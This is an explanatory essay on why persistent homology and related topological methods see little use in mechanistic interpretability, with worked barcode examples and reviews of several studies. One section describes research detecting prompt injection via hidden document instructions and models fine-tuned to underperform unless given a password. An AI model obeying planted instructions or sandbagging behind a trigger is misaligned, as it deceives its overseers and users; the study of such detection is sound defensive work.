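# Why topological data analysis is rarely used in mechanistic interpretability

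## What a barcode measures and what circuit research asks

Topological data analysis (TDA) is a branch of applied mathematics that describes the shape of a cloud of points by properties that survive stretching and bending, such as how many separate pieces the cloud has or how many holes it surrounds. Its main tool, persistent homology, dates from the early 2000s, and researchers in neuroscience, materials science, cosmology and other fields have since adopted it. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers design a network's training process, but nobody writes the procedure the trained network follows, so researchers have to recover it from the numbers inside the network.

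Those numbers form clouds of points, some with striking shapes. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, the seven days of the week lie roughly on a circle. Interpretability researchers seldom use persistent homology to find more such circles, although it seems well suited to the task because it can detect a circle without any information about what the points mean. The blog post *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* recounts that researchers found the weekday circle with a sparse autoencoder (explained below) and by looking at plots. Whether they are missing something depends on what persistent homology measures and on what they want to know.

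### Activations, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies two small open models. In the smaller one, Pythia-70M, the activation of an apostrophe at one layer is a list of 512 numbers. The activations of many tokens, each treated as a point in 512-dimensional space, form a point cloud.

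A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as the current token being an apostrophe. A feature usually doesn't have its own number in the list. The coordinate that responds most to apostrophes, for example, also carries other information. The leading explanation is superposition, the representation of many features at once as a sum of vectors in a shared space. A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore use the same 512 numbers for apostrophes, last names, court cases and thousands of other things, as long as only a few of them occur at any one token. Superposition is still a hypothesis. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that it is unclear whether the idea is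 fundamentally right or merely useful.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the sum. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the large one, and it has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x, multiplies it by a matrix M, adds a vector b and replaces every negative result with zero, which gives a code c = ReLU(Mx + b). The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

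x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

The vectors f₁, f₂ and so on are the decoder directions, which together make up the dictionary. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the other term penalises large codes, which drives most entries of c to zero and makes the code sparse. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' set-ups, the dictionary had twice as many directions as the activation had numbers. Entry 556 of one such code was active mostly on apostrophes.

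A label like "apostrophe" is a guess until someone tests it, usually with an intervention, which means changing an activation and observing how the network's output changes. When the researchers removed direction 556 from the activations, the score for "s", the letter that follows the apostrophe in "let's", fell more than the score for any other possible next token. In another experiment, the model read a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, where the natural next word is "Bob". The researchers ran the model on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place, saved the sparse codes, copied selected entries into the run on the original sentence, and measured how close the predictions came to those of the Vanessa run. They needed fewer edits with dictionary directions than with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most.

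A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular computation. In a small part of one circuit from the same paper, a feature in the fifth layer is active inside parentheses and raises the score of a closing parenthesis. The researchers traced this feature back to the features in earlier layers that activate it.

### How persistent homology builds a barcode

Persistent homology starts from a point cloud and a way to measure the distance between any two points. For activations, this could be straight-line distance or a measure based on the angle between two vectors. The analyst chooses the measure, and Chazal and Michel (2017) warn in *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* that this choice can be critical to revealing interesting structure.

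A finite set of points has no shape of its own beyond being so many separate dots. The analyst gives it one by choosing a distance r and joining every two points that lie no more than r apart. Wherever three points are all joined to each other, the triangle between them becomes solid. Four points that are all joined give a solid tetrahedron, and the rule continues in the same way for larger groups. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale r. Formally, a group of points belongs to it exactly when every pairwise distance in the group is at most r. (Some authors draw a ball of radius r around each point and join the points whose balls touch, so that their r is half of the one here.)

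Homology then counts the complex's connected components (H0), its loops (H1) and its enclosed voids, like the inside of a balloon (H2). Three edges that form a triangle make a loop, but they enclose no hole if the triangle is solid. To find the number of holes, the standard method counts the independent loops along the edges, which equals edges minus points plus components, and then subtracts those that the solid triangles fill.

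The answer depends heavily on r. When r is tiny, no points are connected, and when r is huge, every point is connected to every other and the complex is a single component with no holes. Persistent homology uses every value of r instead of picking one. As r rises from zero, the complex grows and never loses any part, so one can track each component and loop from one scale to the next. At r = 0, every point is its own component. When two components merge, one record ends and the other continues, until a single component remains that never disappears. A loop appears when a new edge closes a ring that no triangles fill, and it disappears once triangles fill it. A bar is the range of scales over which one component, loop or void exists, and the barcode is the set of all bars.

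### Seven points on a circle

Seven points equally spaced on a circle of radius 1 can stand for the days of the week. The straight-line distance between two points k steps apart is 2 sin(kπ/7). The only three distances are about 0.87 between neighbours, 1.56 between points two steps apart and 1.95 between points three steps apart. Each distance separates seven of the 21 pairs, so the complex changes at only three values of r.

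| Scale r | What the complex contains | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.87 | seven separate points | 7 | 0 |
| 0.87 to 1.56 | seven edges, no triangles | 1 | 1 |
| 1.56 to 1.95 | 14 edges, seven triangles | 1 | 1 |
| 1.95 and above | all 21 edges, all 35 triangles | 1 | 0 |

At r = 2 sin(π/7), about 0.87, all seven neighbouring pairs join at once. Six of those edges are enough to connect all the points, so six of the seven component bars end at this scale. The seventh edge closes the ring and creates a loop. The formula also gives one loop, since seven edges minus seven points plus one component is one.

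At 1.56 each point also joins the points two steps away, so every three consecutive days, such as Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, form a solid triangle. With fourteen edges, seven points and one component, there are 14 − 7 + 1 = 8 independent loops. The seven triangles fill seven of them, leaving one. The triangles form a closed band around the rim but leave the middle open, because any triangle containing the centre of the circle needs at least one side that spans three steps.

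Those sides appear at r = 2 sin(3π/7), about 1.95. All the points are now within distance r of each other, so the complex is a single solid body and the loop disappears. The full barcode has six H0 bars from 0 to 0.87, one H0 bar that starts at 0 and never ends, and one H1 bar from 0.87 to 1.95. *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle* (Adamaszek and Adams, 2015) proves a general theorem for any number of equally spaced points, which gives the same result.

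Their theorem also shows how the bar depends on the number of points. With twelve points, one for each month, the loop appears at about 0.52 and vanishes at about 1.73. The ratio of the bar's two ends rises from 2.2 for the week to 3.3 for the year, though the circle is the same. Four points give a ratio of only 1.4, and three points give no loop, because the triangle is filled in as soon as its edges appear. So even a perfect ring has a fairly short bar if it has few points. With six points, between r = 1.73 and r = 2, every point is joined to all the others except the one opposite, and the complex is the surface of an octahedron, which is hollow. The barcode then contains an H2 bar, which represents a void, even though the six points lie in a plane. Some bars therefore come from the construction itself and not from a hole in the data.

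The barcode depends only on the distances between the points, so shuffling the day names while leaving the points in place doesn't change it. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, and all 360 have the same barcode. The barcode shows that there is a loop, but not which point is Monday or whether Tuesday is next to it. An extension of the method, circular coordinates, assigns each point an angle along the loop, but the meaning of the angle still has to be determined separately.

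### Long bars, short bars and chance

Researchers usually read long bars in a barcode as structure and short bars as noise. A stability theorem, which Chazal and Michel present in general form, supports this reading. If every point in the cloud moves by at most ε, the ends of each bar shift by at most 2ε, and only bars no longer than 4ε can appear or vanish. The weekday bar in the example has length 1.08, so it survives if the points each move by less than 0.27, which is more than a quarter of the circle's radius. A bar of length 0.05 could result from displacements of little more than 0.01. In the blog post on feature manifolds, twenty points sampled at uneven spacing from a unit circle still produced a single loop, with a bar from 0.85 to 1.79.

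Bars also arise where there is no structure. In any random scatter, some four points will sit near the corners of an empty square. If the sides have length 1, a loop appears when they join at r = 1 and vanishes when the diagonals join at √2. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) works through this example. A large cloud contains many such chance loops, and *Maximally Persistent Cycles in Random Geometric Complexes* (Bobrowski, Kahle and Skraba, 2015) proves that if n points fall uniformly at random in a box, the largest ratio of a loop's end to its start grows in proportion to log n / log log n. This growth is slow, roughly from 3.6 to 5.3 (times a constant) as n goes from a thousand to a million, but it has no upper limit. No fixed length therefore separates real loops from chance ones, so the analyst needs a null model, meaning data without the structure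 in question, to show how long a bar can arise by chance.

There are several ways to get one. The most ambitious comes from Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*. They took random clouds from boxes, spheres, tori and other spaces, along with patches of photographs and audio recordings, and looked at the ratio of end to start for every noise bar. After a transformation, the ratios followed what looked like the same curve in every case. For the Vietoris–Rips complex the transformation is

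ℓ = log log(end / start) + B

where B is a shift that sets the average of ℓ over the barcode to −0.577. If the curve is the one they propose, a skewed bell shape that statisticians call the left-skewed Gumbel distribution, then a noise bar reaches a value of ℓ or more with probability exp(−e^ℓ). That gives each bar its own p-value with hardly any assumptions about the data. The law is a conjecture with extensive experiments behind it and no proof as yet.

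The law also describes large point clouds. Because B is computed from the barcode under test, a barcode with a single loop always gives ℓ = −0.577 and a p-value of 0.57, however long the bar. The seven points for the days of the week produce such a barcode. Their loop is as clean as possible, but the test has no other loops to compare it with. Small sets of concepts need another null model, such as the barcodes of many comparable sets of points that are not expected to form a ring.

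Some researchers dispute that short bars are noise. In *Persistent homology detects curvature*, Bubenik, Hull and colleagues (2019) sampled points from disks of constant curvature, which have no holes, and showed that the short bars carry enough information to recover the curvature. *Topology Applied to Machine Learning* (2021) surveys applications in which short bars were the most useful for distinguishing classes of data. Null models are still needed when looking for a circular variable, because that search depends on finding a hole, and a short bar may reflect curvature or texture without being evidence of one.

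### Two kinds of question

The procedure's only input is a table of distances between activations, without the network's weights or outputs. It therefore needs no labels, but two networks with identical activations at some layer would also have identical barcodes there, even if only one of them used the ring in its later layers.

Sharkey and colleagues describe the reverse-engineering form of circuit research as three steps: decompose the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. A good description of a part covers both what makes it active and what happens downstream when it is. For a model that correctly names the day three days after Monday, a persistent-homology analysis of its weekday activations tests whether they form a loop, and at what scales. A circuit analysis tries to determine which components wrote "Monday" into the activation, which ones read it,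 how the "three" came in, and whether the answer changes from Thursday to Friday when the researcher replaces Monday's activation with Tuesday's. A loop might be a valuable clue, since it suggests that the model could be adding angles, but it doesn't answer any of these four questions.

Interpretability researchers do raise questions about shape, however. Sharkey and colleagues criticise sparse dictionaries for breaking activations into single directions without explaining how those directions are arranged. They don't settle how much of the arrangement matters. If a network's behaviour depends only on which features are present, or on how a few close neighbours relate, researchers can keep treating an activation as a bag of features. If it depends on how all the features lie relative to one another, they will need a way to measure the overall shape.

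## The view that topology is being overlooked

Some researchers think that persistent homology and related methods can already measure this overall shape, and that interpretability research neglects them. To support this view, they need to show that the methods are rare in interpretability, which is fairly easy, and that wider use would add something, which is harder.

### How rare the use is

The most systematic evidence comes from *Exploring the Potential of Topological Data Analysis for Explainable Large Language Models* (2026), a scoping review (one that maps a field without ranking its results). Sekuloski, Kitanovski and colleagues searched six databases for work from January 2018 to August 2025 that combined TDA, language models and a term such as "interpretability" or "robustness". They collected 451 records, 241 of them duplicates, read 99 papers in full and kept 26. That total overstates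 the amount of work on language models, because the criteria also admitted studies of image networks whose methods might carry over to them.

Of the 26 studies, 11 (about 42%) compute full persistent homology. More than four fifths of those use it to describe or diagnose a network's representations as a whole. The reviewers list four purposes, none of which is tracing circuits: analyzing representation structure, attention, robustness and changes in activations. They add that papers in this area seldom test whether a topological difference could be due to chance.

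These figures don't show what share of interpretability papers use TDA, which nobody seems to have counted. The six databases also don't cover blogs, where interpretability researchers publish a good deal of their work. The search would have missed the blog post on feature manifolds, whose author looked for loops in clusters of SAE features.

Another sign that such work is rare is that David and Fomin, in July 2026, described their study as the first to use persistent homology to detect topology type in language models, meaning the kind of shape a set of activations forms. Whether they are right depends on how one reads the claim. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* that researchers had applied persistent homology to smaller networks years before. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large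 Language Models*, had also followed a loop of month names through the open language model Mistral 7B, though only as a small demonstration in an appendix.

It is harder to document why so few people use the method, because few interpretability researchers have published their reasons for not using it. Most of the stated reasons come from people who favour TDA. Sekuloski and colleagues write that exact persistent homology is impractical for the large sets of activations from modern language models. Gunnar Carlsson, a mathematician who helped to develop persistent homology and now advocates topological methods for interpretability, accepts that applying them directly to a language model's raw activations or weights yields limited insight.

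Other reasons are inferred from what researchers do. Those who found circles with different tools presumably felt no need for a barcode. In their long review, Sharkey and colleagues discuss principal components, matrix factorisation and sparse dictionaries as ways to take activations apart, but include no section on topology. However, someone who had never heard of persistent homology would behave the same way as someone who had considered and rejected it, so we can't tell from what researchers do whether they are overlooking the method or have no use for it.

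### A list of features without a map

The advocates start from Sharkey and colleagues' admission that sparse dictionaries leave the arrangement of features unexplained. The gap matters because sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, is according to Sharkey and colleagues the most popular unsupervised way to decompose activations. The advocates think a researcher may need to know the arrangement to explain why a network treats some features alike and others differently.

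Fay and colleagues go further, arguing that an SAE can miss structure that exists only in the relations between activations, because it breaks up one activation at a time. Its dictionary is also specific to one set of weights, which makes it hard to compare two models, or the same model before and after further training. A barcode uses no coordinates, so barcodes from different models can be compared directly. This is an advantage, but a limited one, because two models can have similar barcodes while representing quite different things.

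Carlsson argues that a set of features becomes much easier to use once it has a geometry. For example, Fourier analysis, which breaks signals into waves, depends on the circular geometry of periodic data. He also compares SAE features to the columns of a very wide table, like those in genetics, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a few hundred patients. With that many columns, some will match any outcome by chance, and the real effects often come from many genes acting together. Analysts therefore need a way to find meaningful groups of columns. In a breast cancer dataset with 272 patients and 1,500 genes, a topological graph of the patients revealed a group in which everyone survived, and a second graph, of the genes, made it easier to see which genes distinguished that group.

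Carlsson has a commercial interest in the method. His company, BluelightAI, develops topological software and used it to build his language-model examples. The company's post *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family* offers similar tools for exploring two small Qwen3 models. The features come from cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs.

### Mapper and the features of GPT-2 small

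The method behind Carlsson's graphs is Mapper, or rather a family of methods under that name. It turns a point cloud into a graph, in four steps:

1. The analyst chooses a filter function, which assigns a number to every point, such as its position along one axis.
2. The analyst divides the range of that number into overlapping intervals. The sets of points that fall in these intervals form a cover of the data.
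3. A clustering algorithm groups nearby points within each interval, and every cluster becomes a node of the graph.
4. An edge joins two nodes whenever their clusters have a point in common, which can happen because the intervals overlap.

For example, suppose the seven weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at the far right. The filter is the horizontal coordinate, which runs from −0.90 for Thursday and Friday to 1 for Monday. The intervals are −1 to −0.2, −0.3 to 0.7, and 0.6 to 1. The clustering joins days no more than 1 apart, so it directly joins only neighbours. The left interval contains one cluster, Wednesday to Saturday, and the right interval contains one, Sunday to Tuesday. The middle interval contains two, Tuesday with Wednesday and Saturday with Sunday, because the circle passes through it twice. Each middle cluster shares one day with the left cluster and one with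 the right, so the graph is a ring of four nodes.

If the clustering distance rises from 1 to 1.6, Sunday and Tuesday join in the middle interval, so its two clusters merge and the ring collapses into a line of three nodes. Mapper doesn't sweep through every scale as the barcode does, so its results can depend heavily on the settings. Sekuloski and colleagues report that researchers usually try several reasonable settings and trust the patterns that persist across them.

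Carlsson's clearest result comes from VGG16, an image-recognition network, and no result from language models is as clear. He and his colleagues treated the weights of each neuron as a point, kept the points in dense regions and built a graph for each layer. In the first two layers the graph was a circle, and the neurons around it detected gradients from light to dark in different directions. Gradient direction is a circular variable, and the graph revealed it without labels.

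For GPT-2 small, the researchers compared SAE features trained by OpenAI using cosine similarity (a measure of the angle between two vectors) and built a graph in which each node is a group of similar features. In one part of the graph, three nodes form a progression. The first responds to phrases such as "attributed to" and "associated with", the second to words such as "connect" and "belong", and the third to phrases such as "in conjunction with" and "according to". Carlsson interprets the sequence as increasingly explicit ways of expressing a relationship. In another graph, a long arm runs from abstract ideas through more active and definite terms to the names of particular people and organisations.

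These labels are the researchers' interpretations, and they chose which features in each node to describe. The node with people and organisations, for example, also contains many features related to mathematics and programming. Carlsson doesn't compare the results with ordinary clustering, which might have found the same groups, or intervene on GPT-2 small to test whether it uses the arrangement. The examples also lend little support to persistent homology in particular, because a progression or an arm has no hole and so wouldn't produce a loop in a barcode.

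A graph like this could still help researchers choose what to test. While preparing a notebook to accompany the work, one of its developers found a large group of features that respond to the previous token, most of which had misleading automatic labels. The developer suggested that a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, might write or read all of them. This would be a claim about a circuit, which researchers could test by intervening on the head, but the developer hadn't yet checked it.

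### Normal and adversarial inputs

Studies that use persistent homology itself on language models mostly describe large clouds of unrelated inputs. Fay and colleagues studied how such clouds change under two kinds of attack. In the first, a document given to the model contains hidden instructions that compete with the user's request. In the second, someone fine-tunes (further trains) the model to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. They tested the first attack on six models with between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters and the second on two of them.

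For the hidden-instruction attack, each point was the activation of an input's last token at one layer. The researchers drew 64 samples of 4,096 normal activations and 64 of 4,096 adversarial ones at each layer they analysed. They summarised each sample's H0 and H1 barcodes with 41 statistics, such as the number of loops and the average scale at which components merge. They then dropped statistics that largely repeated others, and a simple classifier distinguished the normal samples from the adversarial ones without error in all six models.

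The adversarial clouds were more spread out and had fewer loops, which formed at larger scales and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this topological compression. The full pattern held across layers in three of the models. In each of the other three, one part of it reversed or varied at some layers. For instance, the number of loops had no consistent trend in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

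The perfect accuracy is weak evidence that topology is useful here. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that separates two classes with a flat boundary, classified individual activations from Mistral 7B with 99.5% accuracy at the first layer and 100% at the four later layers tested. The barcode classifier had an easier task because each of its examples pooled 4,096 inputs of the same kind, and averaging that many independent values shrinks random variation by a factor of 64. It also can't classify a single prompt. Its examples weren't independent either, because drawing 64 samples of 4,096 takes 262,144 activations per class and the whole test set contains only about 62,000 inputs, so the samples used for training and testing must overlap.

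Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods separate the two classes well, and say that their main aim is to describe how the geometry differs. The most informative of their 41 statistics was the average length of the H0 bars, which measures how far apart neighbouring parts of the cloud lie. This average depends on scale, so doubling the length of every activation would double it without changing the cloud's shape. The researchers argue that the H0 and H1 statistics are strongly correlated, so the prominence of an H0 statistic doesn't make the loops, which H1 describes, unimportant. But they don't try to interpret any of the loops.

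A second analysis in the same paper gets closer to the network's workings because it builds a separate point cloud for each input. Each point is a neuron, plotted by its value at one layer against its value at the next. Activations change little from layer to layer, so most points lie near the diagonal, and loops form where neurons depart from it. In Mistral 7B, normal inputs began with more loop structure than adversarial ones, and the balance shifted markedly around layer 12. Shuffling the neurons' indices removed the signal, so it depended on which neuron in one layer corresponded to which in the next. The analysis gives circuit researchers a range of layers to examine, but no particular neuron or connection.

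The paper's most direct link to behaviour comes from a measure that isn't topological. Fay and colleagues used principal components to measure how evenly the activations around each point spread over different directions. In the middle layers, the spread was more even than normal for attacks that the model carried out or ignored, while the attacks it refused fell into a more compressed region.

### Changes during fine-tuning

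Persistent homology might be more useful for following a model through training, when researchers often don't know in advance what will change. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, fine-tuned four models of one to seven billion parameters on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture. They saved the models every five steps early in training and recorded last-token activations for fixed sets of 250 prompts. From each resulting point cloud, they drew 64 overlapping samples of 160 points and computed barcodes. Anthea Monod, a mathematician at Imperial College London, co-wrote both this study and the one on adversarial inputs, and both use the same 41 statistics.

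The researchers measured the speed of change using the Wasserstein distance between the H1 barcodes of successive checkpoints. This distance is the smallest total amount that the ends of the bars must move to turn one barcode into the other. In all four models it rose to an early peak and then fell, peaking at around step 20 in Gemma-3-1B and between steps 5 and 10 in Mistral 7B. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data, the first third of training accounted for significantly more of the total change than it did when the researchers shuffled the checkpoints.

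Malhotra and colleagues also detected the burst with simpler measurements. The centre of the cloud, its total variance and the average distance between its points all changed quickly at the start. In Gemma-3-1B, the movement of the centre and the change in variance had subsided by about step 35, but the barcodes continued to change. They conclude that persistent homology detects reorganisation that the simpler measurements miss.

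These comparisons don't exclude the less interesting explanation that the changes in the barcode come from chance loops. A random Gaussian cloud with the same number of points and dimensions produced about 238 loops, so the model's clouds may also contain many such loops, whose bars would shift whenever individual points moved. If the points kept drifting in different directions, the barcode could keep changing after the centre, variance and average distance had settled. The average distance each point travels between checkpoints would be a more demanding comparison, because movements in opposite directions wouldn't cancel out.

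The random cloud also casts doubt on persistence entropy, which measures how evenly the total length of a barcode is divided among its bars. It was about 5.07 for the H0 bars of the random cloud, close to the values for the fine-tuned models. A sample of 160 points has 159 finite H0 bars, so the highest possible entropy is ln 159, which is also about 5.07. Both kinds of cloud were therefore near the maximum, with bars of almost equal length. Malhotra and colleagues recognise that such single numbers are uninformative and rely on how the whole set of statistics changes.

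The barcodes were less informative about what the models were learning. During the early burst, they did not statistically distinguish the three kinds of training data in any of the three models for which the researchers repeated the runs. Differences emerged by the end of training, but the researchers had only one full-length run for each model and kind of data, too few for their planned significance test. The changes also went in much the same direction, and harmless data generally caused the largest shift.

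The barcodes did change before the models' behaviour was visibly different. Three of the four models refused only about 2–3% of harmful prompts throughout. Compared with the change in next-token probabilities, a finer measure than the refusal rate, the barcode's peak came five steps earlier in five of nine cases and at the same step in the other four. Five steps was the smallest gap the checkpoints could resolve. The method can therefore show when a model's activations are reorganising, but a researcher would need other tools to find which features or components are responsible.

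### Following holes from layer to layer

Gardinazzi and colleagues studied how the shape of a point cloud changes as the data pass through a model. Ordinary persistent homology examines one layer at increasing distance scales. They used an extension, zigzag persistence, which keeps the rule for joining points fixed and moves through the layers. At each layer, their method links every point to its four nearest neighbours and fills in the triangles and larger groups to form a complex. Points that are neighbours at one layer may not be at the next, so the complex can lose parts as well as gain them. The method matches holes in successive layers using an intermediate complex that contains only the parts common to both. Each bar records the layers through which a hole survives.

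The main experiments used four models of about seven or eight billion parameters, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia, each with 32 layers. The points were last-token activations from film-review sentences and other texts, in 16 sets of 500 prompts. One of the main measures was the share of holes at layer a that survive all the way to layer b:

Z(a, b) = (holes present from a to b) / (holes present at a)

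The results suggested four phases. In the early layers, many loops appear and quickly vanish, which means the prompts are changing neighbours rapidly. Loops that form in the middle layers tend to last longest. Smaller adjustments follow, and then there is another large rearrangement in the last two or three layers. The pattern was broadly similar across the models and kinds of text.

The researchers then tested whether the phases matter to performance by removing blocks of five neighbouring layers and measuring the accuracy of the remaining network. Theirs is the only one of the three persistent-homology studies to intervene on the network. Without early layers, the models did little better than chance on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Removing layers after the middle did much less damage, unless the block was at the end of the network.

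They also used persistence to choose which layers to prune, and compared the choice with those of two existing methods that prune layers whose inputs and outputs are similar. Those two methods selected the same layers as each other. The table gives the layers removed and the resulting percentage accuracy on WinoGrande and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model | Layers removed: zigzag / similarity | MMLU: full / zigzag / similarity | WinoGrande: full / zigzag / similarity |
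|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20–27 / 21–28 | 45.7 / 37.4 / 44.0 | 74.4 / 68.7 / 67.7 |
| Llama 3 | 20–28 / 20–28 | 65.1 / 53.4 / 53.4 | 77.1 / 70.0 / 70.0 |
| Mistral | 20–29 / 19–28 | 62.4 / 53.2 / 38.2 | 77.4 / 66.5 / 63.8 |
| Pythia | 19–29 / 18–28 | not tested | 63.3 / 55.7 / 58.1 |

Neither approach is consistently better. They selected the same layers for Llama 3, and for the other models their blocks differ by one layer at each end. That small shift raised Mistral's MMLU score by 15 points and lowered Llama 2's by almost seven. Persistence thus identified roughly the same expendable region as a simpler comparison of activations. The test supports the claim that the later middle layers matter less to performance, but it doesn't show what any layer computes. A loop through several unrelated film reviews has no obvious meaning, and the model processes each review separately, so it never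 processes the whole loop at once.

The month example is different because its points belong to a single concept. Gardinazzi and colleagues gave Mistral twelve prompts asking which month comes four months after a given one, and joined each activation to its two nearest neighbours. A loop lasted from layer 5 to layer 14 at the position of the month's name, and another lasted from layer 21 to layer 32 at the position where the model produces its answer. A circuit researcher could use those ranges to decide where to intervene. But the example includes no intervention, and no comparison with twelve unrelated words to show how often such a loop arises by chance. The loop was also already known, because the researchers borrowed the task from earlier work that had found the circle of months by other means.

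## The view that fitting known shapes is enough

In the month example, the researchers knew which month each of their twelve points represented. Anyone with labels like these can fit a shape to the activations directly, so a barcode might add little. Researchers who build shape-fitting methods mostly compare them with principal components and linear probes, not with persistent homology, so they imply the argument against topology more often than they state it.

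The argument is still strong. A barcode for the seven weekdays shows that they form a loop. A fit can also show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, give each new activation a position on the circle, and supply a direction in which to push it. A circuit researcher needs all three to test whether a model computes with the circle, for example by adding angles.

Labels also help separate a concept from everything else in the activation. If a prompt mentions a date, a person and an action, all three affect the distance between its activation and another prompt's. A map fitted to date labels can discard the directions that don't vary with the date.

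### Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, fit many candidate shapes to the same activations and compare the results. The researcher starts by giving each input a numerical label y and choosing how far apart two labels should be if the hypothesis is right. For a circle, y runs from 0 to 1 around the year, and the distance is

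d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|

For seven evenly spaced weekdays, this gives 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95, the three distances in the worked barcode example. For a line, the distance is δ. For clusters, it is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between inputs with different labels.

Classical multidimensional scaling then turns the table of distances into coordinates. It squares the distances to form a matrix D and computes B = −½HDH, where H is the matrix that subtracts averages. The leading eigenvectors of B, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, give the coordinates Y of the ideal points. Up to here the method has used only the labels. The activations X come in at the last step, a regression that finds the linear map from activations to ideal points (with X and Y both centred):

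W = YᵀX(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹

The constant α keeps the map from fitting noise too closely. To judge the fit, the researchers apply W to activations they held back and compute the stress:

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

The sums run over all pairs of points. A stress of zero means every distance matches the ideal one. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so a higher score means a better fit.

In most of the prompts, three people do something at different times and the model has to name one of them, such as the person who did it first. The table gives average scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct over 500 random resamples of the data. It omits two other shapes, variants of the circle and the semicircle.

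| What the labels measure | Line | Logarithmic line | Semicircle | Circle | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | 1.85 | 1.23 | 2.15 | 2.27 | 0.46 |
| Duration | 1.87 | 2.94 | 2.10 | 1.87 | 1.16 |
| Year of a historical event | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.99 | 1.71 | 0.58 |
| Time of day | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.21 | 0.89 |

Most of the best-fitting shapes make sense. Dates wrap around, so a circle fits them best. Durations from a day to several years fit a logarithmic line, though the researchers caution that this may be because they chose roughly logarithmic durations. The shape also depends on the task. When the prompt asked who did something in a particular season, the activations for the same dates formed clusters by the end of the prompt. The best-fitting shapes were mostly the same across models from three families.

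The margins between shapes are often small. For dates, the stress is about 0.10 for the circle and 0.12 for the semicircle, if the logarithms are natural. Yet the circle puts 31 December next to 1 January, while the semicircle puts them at opposite ends. A loop in a barcode is meant to show whether a curve closes, and an overall score based on every pair of dates is a rather crude way to decide that.

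Supervised fitting is easy to try, however. UKP Lab's Python package *Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* provides several ready-made shapes and a scikit-learn-style interface.

### The Manifold Probe

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, removes the need to choose a shape, though not the need for labels. The method assumes that an activation is a sum x = φ(z) + η. Here z is the value of the concept, such as a year, φ(z) is the corresponding point on the feature manifold, and η is everything else in the activation. The manifold can be written as

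φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

where each f is a function of the concept's value and each u is a direction in activation space. An ordinary linear probe fixes one function in advance, usually the year itself, and tests whether a weighted sum of the activation's numbers can predict it. The Manifold Probe searches for the functions that such sums predict best, by minimising

Σ(f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂∫f″(z)² dz

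The weights w and the constant b make the prediction. The λ₁ term penalises large weights, and the λ₂ term penalises functions that bend sharply. Each function must have a mean of zero and a mean square of one. Otherwise the search would settle on f = 0, which is perfectly predictable but carries no information. Each new function must also be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Modell builds the functions from a fixed set of smooth curves, which turns the search into an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution. A second regression, of the activations on each function, gives the directions u.

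For example, if the weekdays lay on a perfect circle and k counted the days from Monday, the best-predicted functions would be √2 cos(2πk/7) and √2 sin(2πk/7), or a rotated version of the pair. Plotting one against the other would draw the circle. If the days lay on a straight line, the only such function would be a rescaled k. The researcher therefore doesn't have to guess that the shape is closed, but does have to know which day belongs to each activation.

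Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b, an open model with 32 layers, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States. At layer 16, the most predictable function of time was very close to the year itself, but the probe also found others. After a rotation to make them easier to interpret, the first five functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The corresponding weighted sums explained between 34% and 44% of each function's variance on works held back for testing. For places, the best function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude, and many of the first 32, after rotation, picked out individual states.

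The probe also gives a steering vector for every year. Modell took 1,400 works, asked the model when each came out, and added 100 × φ(z), where z was a target year, to the activation of the title's last token. Modell then measured the probability that the model's answer would be within two years of the target. The steering had some success, with the largest effects at layers 8 and 14. It hardly affected whether the model answered with a year at all, except when the target was in the 1950s. The steering's success is evidence that the model uses the direction the probe found. Modell doesn't compare the results with steering along a straight line, so it isn't clear how much the curve contributes.

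The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. But the functions became more predictable through the first half of the network and stayed about as predictable after that. The later layers therefore still contained a readable curve at the title's last token, but moving the activation along it no longer changed the answer.

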